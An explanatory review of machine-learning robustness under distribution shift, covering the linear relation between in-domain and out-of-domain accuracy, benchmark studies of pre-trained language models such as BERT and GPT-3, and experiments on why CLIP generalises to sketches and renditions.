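Training on more, and more varied, data was the only intervention that helped against several natural shifts. On ImageNetV2 the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 categories of image was 2.1 points above the line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was 0.23 points below it. When Taori and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller random subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change, so adding more of the same data evidently didn't improve it.

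Taori and colleagues concluded in 2020 that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gap, and that robustness on real data would "likely require new algorithmic ideas", along with a better understanding of how data matters. This was a fair reading of their evidence. They published it around the time GPT-3 appeared, and it partly explains why specialists did not expect scale and variety alone to help much. They did not settle whether a quite different kind of data would help more. They also did not test group DRO, because they knew of no ImageNet model trained with it.

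### Why accuracy in one domain predicts accuracy in another

Older theory gave no reason to expect the straight line. It limited the gap between the two accuracies only by a measure of the distance between the two datasets, which allows almost any gap when the datasets are far apart. To investigate the pattern, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and tested each on data from its training source and on data from elsewhere.

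They plotted the accuracies on a *probit* scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%. On this scale, a straight line fit the accuracies very closely. For 1,060 models trained on small pictures from CIFAR-10, in-domain accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later reconstruction of the test set. For 162 models trained on satellite images from WILDS, the figure was 98.4%. A bigger network, longer training or more data from the same source moved a model up the line but rarely off it. Earlier work had found the same pattern in a reconstruction of the text dataset SQuAD, so it isn't limited to images.

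Miller and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space of $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with direction $\theta$ labels a point by the side of a plane on which it falls. Its accuracy, on the probit scale, is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

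where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal distribution. The shift then shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

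The first term is a straight line. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, so the second term is close to zero and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Classifiers of every design suffer the same loss. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 84% accuracy in-domain should get about 76% out of domain, and one with 97.7% should get about 92%.

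The argument assumes that the shift is independent of what the classifier has learned. That may hold when someone collects a new test set using the original procedure. It clearly fails for HANS, whose makers chose the sentences because they expected models to get them wrong. Miller and colleagues noted that the linear trend also fails in their own model if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift.

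### Shifts that do not follow the line

Classifiers A and B from the start of this section are a small counterexample. In-domain, A is right 95% of the time and B 92%, but on reviews where the shortcut holds only half the time, A falls to 50% and B stays at 92%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that this reversal can occur across a whole family of models. Mislabelled training examples together with irrelevant nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy negative, and shortcuts that overshadow the real signal make such features more plentiful. Anyone who relied on the line and picked the model with the best in-domain score would then get a poor model for out-of-domain data.

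In-domain accuracy does not always predict out-of-domain accuracy on real data. On the tumour slides in WILDS, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. With random noise added to the CIFAR-10 pictures, in-domain accuracy accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy pictures. The figure rose to 93% when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real pictures have. Their simple model had predicted this, because in it the two accuracies fall on a line only if the shift leaves the shape of the clouds unchanged.

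When researchers build a test set by keeping only the examples that one model gets wrong, the relationship between accuracy on the standard test set and accuracy on the new one is no longer a straight line. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, which collects photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network, had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They noted a similar case in language, a test of commonsense inference called Swag, whose makers had filtered it against the models available at the time. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, and two months later BERT scored 86%, one point above a human expert.

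Pre-training is the most important exception for what followed, but in 2021 the evidence on it was mixed. In the model with the two clouds, training data from elsewhere might carry some information about the direction of the shift, and a classifier using it could be above the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate in both domains, but stayed on the old line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images and followed a different one for the wildlife cameras. They guessed that ImageNet shows animals from many angles, which helps with a camera in a new position but would be little use for satellite images, all taken from directly above. ImageNet classifiers applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning also left the line, and lost less accuracy between the two test sets than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. CLIP, which had learned from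 captioned pictures, was slightly above the line.

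## How pre-trained language models performed when tested out of domain

The evidence on pre-trained image models was mixed. Whether pre-trained language models were robust depends on what "robust" means, because researchers use the word for three different things. Suppose an older classifier gets 85% of film reviews right and 75% of restaurant reviews. A pre-trained model that gets 93% and 83% is *more accurate on both*, but it still does ten points worse on restaurant reviews. One that gets 85% and 82% has a *smaller gap* between the two. And a model that gets 80% on both by following a written instruction can do *a task nobody trained it for*, whatever its gap.

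Out-of-domain accuracy, the gap in accuracy between domains, and effective robustness measure different things, so a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the others. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, lists the first two separately. Effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-domain accuracy lies above the line predicting it from in-domain accuracy, is a stricter measure than the gap.

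### Older networks against BERT and RoBERTa

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared thirteen models on seven datasets. They either split a dataset by its labels, such as restaurant reviews by cuisine, or paired two similar datasets, such as short film reviews by experts (SST-2) and long ones by ordinary viewers (IMDb). They trained each model on one part or dataset and tested it on the other. The older models included a word-counting model and LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. The newer ones included BERT in two sizes and RoBERTa, which resembles BERT but learned from more text. The researchers fine-tuned all the newer models, so the experiment did not test how they perform on tasks they were not trained for.

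The differences were largest on sentence similarity, where a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The scores below are correlations with the correct ratings, multiplied by 100. Each cell gives the in-domain score and then the out-of-domain score.

| Trained on, then tested on | LSTM | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, then video captions | 75.7, 38.3 | 91.8, 89.5 | 92.8, 90.5 | 94.2, 94.3 |
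| Video captions, then image captions | 85.9, 45.6 | 92.4, 85.8 | 93.9, 86.8 | 94.9, 90.4 |
| Headlines, then sentences from news | 66.2, −1.9 | 87.0, 69.9 | 88.3, 63.6 | 91.3, 75.5 |
| Sentences from news, then headlines | 46.7, 10.3 | 78.8, 73.0 | 81.6, 71.7 | 86.8, 83.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues' most striking comparison comes from the top row, where an LSTM fell by over 35 points while RoBERTa rose slightly. In the other three rows, RoBERTa lost between 2.9 and 15.8 points, still far less than the LSTM did. After the LSTM was trained on headlines, its ratings of news sentences had no useful relation to the right answers.

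On film reviews, the difference in robustness depended on which reviews the models were trained on. After training on the short expert reviews, BERT Base and one of the older networks both lost 4.4 points on the long ones, though BERT was more accurate on both kinds. After training on the long reviews, four older networks scored between 89.9% and 91.3% on long reviews, and BERT Base scored 91.8%. On the short reviews, the older networks fell to between 63.7% and 83.0%, while BERT fell only to 87.6%. The second comparison is better evidence that BERT's drop is smaller, because the models' accuracies on long reviews were too close to explain much of the difference.

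Several of the other datasets show much less. Across the twelve pairings of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, the LSTM from the table lost an average of 0.8 points and RoBERTa 0.9. RoBERTa was more accurate, but there was little loss for pre-training to reduce. BERT Base, fine-tuned on telephone transcripts from MultiNLI, scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Bowman had seen the same stability across MultiNLI's genres in systems with very little pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues list results for this dataset only for pre-trained models, so their results can't show whether pre-training caused the stability.

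On the news questions in ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the raw drop in accuracy overstates the effect of changing domains. BERT Large trained on CNN articles scored 67.2% on questions about CNN articles and 59.8% on questions about Daily Mail articles, a drop of 7.4 points. But a BERT Large trained on the Daily Mail scored only 61.2% there. By the comparison that Koh and colleagues used for wheat fields, the change of news source lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and the rest of the gap reflects harder questions. The older model lost 1.1 points by the same measure, so pre-training greatly improved accuracy but brought no visible gain in robustness on this shift. The sentence-similarity result holds up under the same comparison. On video captions, RoBERTa scored 94.9 after training on video captions and 94.3 after training on image captions, while the LSTM scored 85.9 and 38.3, respectively.

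Size did not help, as larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a related model, had gaps between in-domain and out-of-domain performance as wide as those of the smaller versions. On headlines and news sentences, BERT Large lost more than BERT Base. DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, did worse on some shifts. More varied pre-training data seemed to help, but the evidence was a comparison of RoBERTa with BERT Large, which differed in more than their data. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the older networks used GloVe word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas BERT had learned from roughly 3 billion.

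Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a classifier's confidence could be used to detect out-of-domain text. They gave classifiers trained on film reviews text from five other sources and flagged any text that a classifier labelled with low confidence. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the out-of-domain texts, the LSTM from the table wrongly flagged 92% of genuine film reviews, close to the 95% expected by chance. BERT Large wrongly flagged 30.5% and RoBERTa 43%. Even BERT Large's error rate is too high for a working safeguard, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded overall that pre-trained models were only "moderately robust".

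### Reading comprehension with only the source of the text changed

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner experiment in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, changing the source of the text and keeping the rest as constant as they could. They built four new test sets for SQuAD, one each from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews of household goods. The paragraphs were similar in length to the originals. Crowd workers wrote the questions under nearly the same instructions as for the original test set, and for the same hourly pay after adjusting for inflation. The team then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard as originally submitted, from BiDAF, a popular older system, to BERT and its successor XLNet.

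On the new Wikipedia questions, scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 F1 points on average. Years of competition on one test set had therefore not inflated the scores much. On the other sources, the losses were uneven:

| Source of the paragraphs | Average loss, models | Average loss, people | Gain for each point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
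| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The people tested were graduate students and postdocs who worked on the paper and had each practised on 500 questions, so they represent careful readers rather than average ones. Still, their scores fell only slightly on the Amazon questions. Those questions were therefore not much harder for careful readers, and difficulty cannot explain the models' losses as it had for the Daily Mail.

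A model that scored ten points higher than another on SQuAD tended to score 13.6 points higher on Amazon reviews, so its drop from SQuAD to Amazon was 3.6 points smaller. But one straight line fit old and new models together fairly well, accounting for 89% of the variation on Amazon, which leaves little room for a large bonus specific to pre-training. These results support the claim that pre-trained models were more accurate both in and out of domain, and that their gap narrowed as it does for more accurate models generally. They show little sign of effective robustness, and they appeared in the same month as the more optimistic comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues.

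### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same questions

Both experiments used models fine-tuned or otherwise trained on the task. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, also tested models that worked from a prompt. They tested over 350 models in all, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. The questions came from sources such as medical articles, school science textbooks and film plots. The researchers drew the usual line through the results of the fully fine-tuned models and measured how far above it the other models' results lay.

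Most of what they varied made no difference to robustness. BERT-like and GPT-like designs were equally robust after fine-tuning with the same kind of output layer, and size had no strong relation to robustness. Methods that train only a small fraction of the weights had no advantage either. RXF and FreeLB, two methods based on adversarial training and designed for robustness, left models on the same line as ordinary fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for images.

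Zero-shot use and in-context learning were the main exceptions, with results well above the line. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. In-context learning therefore narrowed the gap between SQuAD and the other datasets without giving better answers on the latter. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples used to fine-tune GPT-style models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell.

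The zero-shot result is harder to interpret than it looks, because SQuAD is just another unfamiliar dataset to a model that has never trained on it. Similar scores on SQuAD and other datasets therefore show that the datasets are about equally hard for the model. They also show that it can answer questions without task training, which is the third achievement in the film-review example and a considerable one. In-context models are more informative about the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance, because they see examples from SQuAD, though only a few.

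The average over fifteen datasets also hides exceptions such as SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results. Prompted models had no advantage there, apart from two of the larger ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B. Many of the datasets differ from SQuAD in both their text and how people wrote the questions. Miller and colleagues had criticised this kind of comparison for that reason, and pointed out that human scores differ by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, one of the fifteen. Differences in difficulty make the size of a model's drop in score hard to interpret, but they can't explain why two models that do equally well on SQuAD get different scores on another dataset.

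According to *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, GPT-3 needed only a prompt with randomly chosen examples from one domain to generalise to other domains and outperform smaller supervised models there. This is evidence of higher accuracy on unfamiliar text, but the comparison can't identify the cause, because the models differed in size, pre-training and method of adaptation.

### GLUE-X and BOSS

By 2022, more than twenty systems had overtaken the human baseline on the leaderboard for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept GLUE's training data for eight of its tasks but replaced the tests with 15 datasets from elsewhere. For example, sentiment models trained on short film reviews had to judge reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. The team also paid annotators to do the same, after giving them instructions and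 a few in-domain examples.

| | Average on GLUE | Average on the new tests | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 87.1 | 80.1 | 7.0 |
| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 |
| BERT Base, fine-tuned | 82.1 | 64.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-3.5, one example per label | 78.4 | 66.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3, one example per label | 76.5 | 65.0 | 11.5 |

ELECTRA-large, the best of the fine-tuned models, scored above the annotators on GLUE but 5.5 points below them on the new tests. GPT-3.5 was less accurate than ELECTRA-large on both, but its accuracy dropped less from GLUE to the new tests. It scored lower than BERT Base on GLUE but higher on the new tests, so a fine-tuned model can evidently outscore a prompted one on a leaderboard and still do worse on other text. GPT-3.5 also managed eight tasks with one example per label, which supports the claim about tasks a model wasn't trained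 on.

Yang and colleagues asked readers to treat the GPT figures with caution, since the test data might have been in the GPT models' training text. They tested these models on only 1,000 examples per task, and they described the human scores on three tasks as provisional. The average also combines tasks with very different results. ELECTRA scored about 95% on sentiment in the new tests, but its score for judging whether a sentence is acceptable English fell from 74.3 to 37.9, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. People scored only 59 on the new acceptability test. This task accounts for almost a third of ELECTRA's average loss. The new test consists of school exam questions with right and wrong answers filled in, so "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't" counts as unacceptable. GLUE's own version wasn't made from exam questions, and part of the drop probably comes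 from a change in what "acceptable" means.

The paper concludes that a model's design matters more for robustness than its size, but its figures give some evidence that size matters too. In every family with a base and a large version, the large one lost a smaller share of its score. For ELECTRA, the share was 21.1% for the base version and 16.3% for the large one, a bigger difference than between most designs. This need not conflict with the finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that size did not narrow the gap. The larger models were also more accurate on GLUE, and on some shifts, such as the Amazon questions, higher accuracy alone narrows the gap.

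BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, is another collection of out-of-domain tests, with five tasks and twenty groups of samples. According to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), a survey, models that did better in-domain on BOSS also tended to do better out of domain. This fits the familiar line relating the two accuracies. It is evidence that accuracy improved in both settings, but it doesn't show whether any model did better out of domain than its in-domain accuracy would predict.

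### Fewer examples did not always mean more robustness

Awadalla's results suggested that the less a model depends on a task's training data, the fewer quirks of that data it should absorb and the better it should do on other data. Liu, Kumar and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2023). The group included Percy Liang and Robin Jia, who had written the 2017 paper on distracting sentences. The researchers called one model more *sample-efficient* than another if it reached the same in-domain accuracy from fewer labelled examples. To compare models at equal in-domain accuracy, they trained each one on subsets of many sizes and interpolated between the results.

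They tried three changes on 14 datasets for natural language inference, sentiment and question answering. All three made models more sample-efficient, but robustness followed only some of the time:

| Change | Effect on average robustness |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with each example phrased as a prompt | Better for inference and sentiment, but only with little training data |
| Larger BERT models, in five sizes | Better for sentiment, almost unchanged for inference and question answering |
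| More pre-training text for RoBERTa, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens | Better for inference and sentiment, unchanged for question answering |

The benefit of prompt-style fine-tuning disappeared by about 1,000 training examples for inference and about 130 for sentiment. Individual datasets could also show the opposite of the average trend. When Liu and colleagues trained on the short film reviews and tested on the long ones, larger BERT models were less robust. They did better on the short reviews but no better on the long ones, because a model trained on single sentences has to process whole paragraphs, and size did not help with that. The 2020 figures show the same pattern, with BERT Large losing 5.3 points on this shift and BERT Base losing 4.4.

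Most surprisingly, zero-shot results for BERT and for a version of GPT-3 lay on or below the trend of the prompt-style fine-tuned models. The two groups used different tasks and baselines, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Awadalla and colleagues. Awadalla's trend line was based on fully fine-tuned models, while Liu's was based on models fine-tuned with prompts, which were already more robust than ordinary fine-tuned models when training data were scarce. A zero-shot model could therefore be above Awadalla's line but below Liu's. The groups' results still differ on whether zero-shot use gives an advantage on every task, and it appears to give none on inference and sentiment.

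The experiments are narrower than the question in the title. They included no RoBERTa model pre-trained on more than 1 billion tokens (about a third of BERT's total), no fine-tuned model larger than BERT Large, and no in-context learning. The results still refute the general rule, and they give a reason to doubt that pre-training has a single effect called robustness that grows steadily with scale.

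### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) objected more bluntly in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*. They took two sets of film reviews, flipped some of the training labels between positive and negative, and left the test data unchanged. They then scored ten models, of the same types that Hendrycks and colleagues had used, by how little their accuracy changed as the share of wrong labels rose. By this measure, the pre-trained models did worse than LSTMs and some very simple models.

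The title is accurate, but the experiment involves no change of domain, since the training and test reviews come from the same source. The measure also favors models whose accuracy is stable, even if it is mediocre. With 30% of the labels flipped, a simple model that adds up word vectors fell from 80.8% to 80.5%, while RoBERTa fell from 94.9% to 88.7% but was still eight points more accurate. In a summary by type of model, Mishra and colleagues give the pre-trained models 80.4% at this noise level, below the LSTMs' 82.9%, but that figure is for BERT Base alone. In their detailed results, BERT Large scored 88.0% and, like RoBERTa, beat every older model. They found that pre-trained models started with higher accuracy and lost more of it, which is evidence against the claim that these models have a smaller gap under label noise, but not against the claim that they are more accurate.

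### Tests of later models

All the scores so far come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they show how the pattern emerged but are a poor guide to how well current systems perform. Some of the tests were already too easy by then. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 pairings of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022, and fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on them. For 14 of the pairings, at least one model scored above 90% in-domain and lost no more than three points out of domain. Often a small model was enough. The criterion is generous, since only one of the 19 models has to meet it, but the result suggests that researchers will learn little about robustness from those pairings.

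Performance still dropped sharply on many other pairings, including almost all those for checking factual claims and recognising paraphrases. No reading-comprehension model, fine-tuned or prompted, had an F1 above 90 in-domain and a similar score out of domain. The best of the accurate models scored 84.1 on Jia and Liang's paragraphs with distracting sentences, 9.7 points below its ordinary score. The sixteen models of 2017 had averaged 36.4. Gupta and colleagues also prompted Mistral-7B, an openly available model, with a few examples. Its accuracy was similar in-domain and out of domain because both were low, below 70% on inference. They warned that a gap might appear once the in-domain score improved.

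A more basic problem with newer models is that their developers often don't disclose the training text, and Yang and colleagues remarked that nobody had settled what "out of distribution" should mean for such a model. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two test datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it covers. The assumption may be correct, but the results depend on it.

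Other tests alter the style of familiar material. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, bases part of its out-of-distribution score on 9,592 sentences derived from the short film reviews in SST-2. Some replace modern words with old-fashioned ones ("doth" for "do"), and others are paraphrases in a different style. This kind of test made sense for a classifier trained only on modern reviews. But a model trained on a large part of the web was probably trained on both archaic English and SST-2, so a good score is weak evidence that it can handle anything new.

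*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) systematically paraphrased the questions in standard benchmarks and retested the models. Their scores dropped significantly, though their ranking stayed fairly stable. Paraphrasing is a milder change than most of the shifts in the earlier experiments because it preserves the subject and the right answer. The models may be sensitive to phrasing in general, or they may have done better on the original questions because they had seen them during training. Paraphrasing old questions can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would use questions written after a model's training data ends, each in several wordings, because the model could not have seen any of the versions before.

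## How broad pre-training data produces robustness

Questions written after a model's training data ends can't have copies in that data, but they still resemble much of it. That resemblance may be the main reason pre-trained models do well outside a task's training set. Suppose a company fine-tunes a large pre-trained model on film reviews, and the model then does well on restaurant reviews. The model had probably already trained on many thousands of restaurant reviews during pre-training. This explanation, called *coverage*, is that broad pre-training data includes text similar to most "out-of-domain" inputs. The rival explanation, *extrapolation*, is that training on many kinds of text may teach a model features and procedures, such as a general way of recognising disappointment, that also work on kinds of text absent from its training data.

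To separate coverage from extrapolation, a researcher could remove the restaurant reviews from the pre-training text and retrain the model. Its advantage on restaurant reviews should disappear if it came entirely from coverage and survive if it came entirely from extrapolation. But the result depends on whether the researcher removes copies of the test reviews, reviews of the same restaurants, all restaurant reviews, or all reviews. A model might do well after the first two removals and badly after the last.

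The most careful experiments of this kind use images. Different kinds of images are easier to tell apart than different kinds of prose. For example, a person can usually tell a sketch from a photograph at a glance.

### CLIP and five possible causes of its robustness

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. Training moves the two networks' outputs closer together for a picture and its caption, and further apart for mismatched pairs. To classify pictures without task-specific training, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each category, and CLIP chooses the phrase whose output is closest to the picture's.

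Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between the ordinary ImageNet test and ImageNetV2, a later reconstruction of it. The CLIP models lost about 6, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP's advantage is much larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) estimated that a model trained on ImageNet with 68% accuracy on the ImageNet test would classify roughly 14% of the sketches correctly. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 63% on ImageNet and 42% on the sketches.

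CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, and Fang and colleagues considered five as possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell matching pairs of pictures and text from mismatched ones. They ruled out the number of pictures because Taori and colleagues had found that training set size alone did not change effective robustness.

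To test whether learning from language made CLIP robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's labeled training pictures. They then trained a CLIP model on the pictures with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with their category labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted tests, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

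The reverse experiment kept the varied pictures and removed nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues took a network trained only on the pictures in YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They fine-tuned it on the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. The fine-tuned network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

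Prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the gains either. Over a hundred combinations of prompts, some with random words around the category name, changed effective robustness only as much as mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would. Any gain therefore came from lower accuracy. Models trained on ImageNet with three other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation was the kind of pictures in the training set. Language still helped indirectly, because captions let researchers collect varied pictures without paying people to label them. Fang and colleagues attributed the robustness to a "more diverse training distribution", but they did not vary diversity by itself, so their experiments show only that changing the distribution matters. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) pointed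 out that CLIP may have learned better features from varied photographs, or may have trained on many pictures like those in the tests.

In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained models on two sources of pictures, both separately and combined. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues summarise the result, the combined model's effective robustness on a given test lay between those of the two single-source models. Adding a second source can therefore dilute the first. If variety were good in itself, the combined model might be expected to be more robust than either of the others. The result is easier to explain by coverage, since pictures useful for a particular test become a smaller share of the combined data. However, each source already contained several kinds of picture, and the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of any one kind.

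### Removing near matches to the test pictures

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training pictures, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION-400M, an open dataset that other researchers had used to reproduce CLIP. They measured how similar two pictures were by comparing their representations in an existing CLIP model, which reflect both content and style. LAION contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to pictures in LAION, correctly classifying about 35% of those with no close counterpart there and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

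The correlation might not be causal, since common objects drawn in a common way might be both easier to recognize and better represented in the training data. The researchers therefore changed the training data. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was closer to the sketch. This removed about 8 million of 201 million pictures and left the sketches no more similar to the LAION data than to ImageNet. To keep the comparison fair, they also added ImageNet's training pictures to the data. They then trained CLIP again from scratch.

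Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above the 14% expected of an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. On the artworks in ImageNet-R, a similar deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The near matches had therefore helped, but most of CLIP's advantage remained without them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned more general features from the scale and diversity of its training data.

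They also reported a result that favours coverage. Removing the LAION pictures least similar to six ImageNet-based tests halved the deduplicated collection, from 200 million to 100 million, but training on the rest still roughly matched the original performance on those tests. The removed pictures therefore contributed almost nothing to the robustness that these tests measure.

The deletion also had a limitation, which its designers acknowledged. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats, horses and chairs. CLIP could have learned from photographs what dogs look like and from the other sketches how sketching changes an object's appearance, then combined the two. That would be real generalisation, but narrower than recognising sketches after seeing only photographs.

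### Removing every sketch and painting

The 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues closed this gap by removing the whole style. Annotators sorted 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures into natural images, renditions (which have flat or simplified textures) and ambiguous cases such as collages. The researchers used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection, and accepted only pictures that the classifiers labelled with high confidence. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. After the deletions for all six tests, the data from the 2023 experiment still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or more than 11 million pictures.

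They then trained CLIP models on 57 million pictures of different kinds, and tested them on natural images and renditions, after removing wrongly sorted pictures from the tests:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

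When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them but almost none on natural images. Replacing less than a quarter of the training images with renditions restored the lost accuracy. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images alone was evidently not closing the gap.

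The strict sorting removed ambiguous pictures along with the renditions, so the first and third rows differ in more than one way. The second row avoids this problem because it adds only clear renditions to the natural images.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. After the first deletion, CLIP could still recognise a sketched dog, probably with help from sketches of other things. After the second, it had no sketches to learn from and did much worse. Having seen the style mattered far more than having seen the particular object in that style. But 17.8% is well above guessing, so photographs alone taught the model something about drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

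On other shifts, where the test images were photographs, for example of objects from unusual viewpoints, models trained only on natural images were about as robust as models trained on all of LAION. These tests can't separate the two explanations in the same way, because nobody had removed photographs with unusual viewpoints from the training data.

### When both training sources enter the baseline

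Effective robustness also depends on which test counts as in-domain. Suppose one classifier has learned from film reviews and another from restaurant reviews, and a researcher tests both on hotel reviews:

| Classifier trained on | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Restaurant reviews | 80% | 90% | 82% |

The restaurant and film classifiers are equally good on hotel reviews, and each looks robust only when a researcher treats the other's training domain as in-domain. When film reviews are the in-domain baseline, for example, the restaurant classifier looks impressively robust because it does better on hotels than on films.

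*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023) found that this had happened with CLIP. Earlier comparisons had used ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, although CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet. By that measure, CLIP models trained on YFCC were more robust on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet. When Shi and colleagues instead used accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC as the baseline, the ImageNet models were mostly more robust.

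Their remedy was to predict out-of-domain accuracy from accuracy on both sources at once, fitting a plane instead of a line:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(f) = w_1\,\text{logit}\,\text{acc}_1(f) + w_2\,\text{logit}\,\text{acc}_2(f) + b$$

Here $\beta(f)$ is the predicted accuracy, $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are a model's accuracies on the two in-domain tests, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are fitted parameters. The logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, has much the same effect as the probit.

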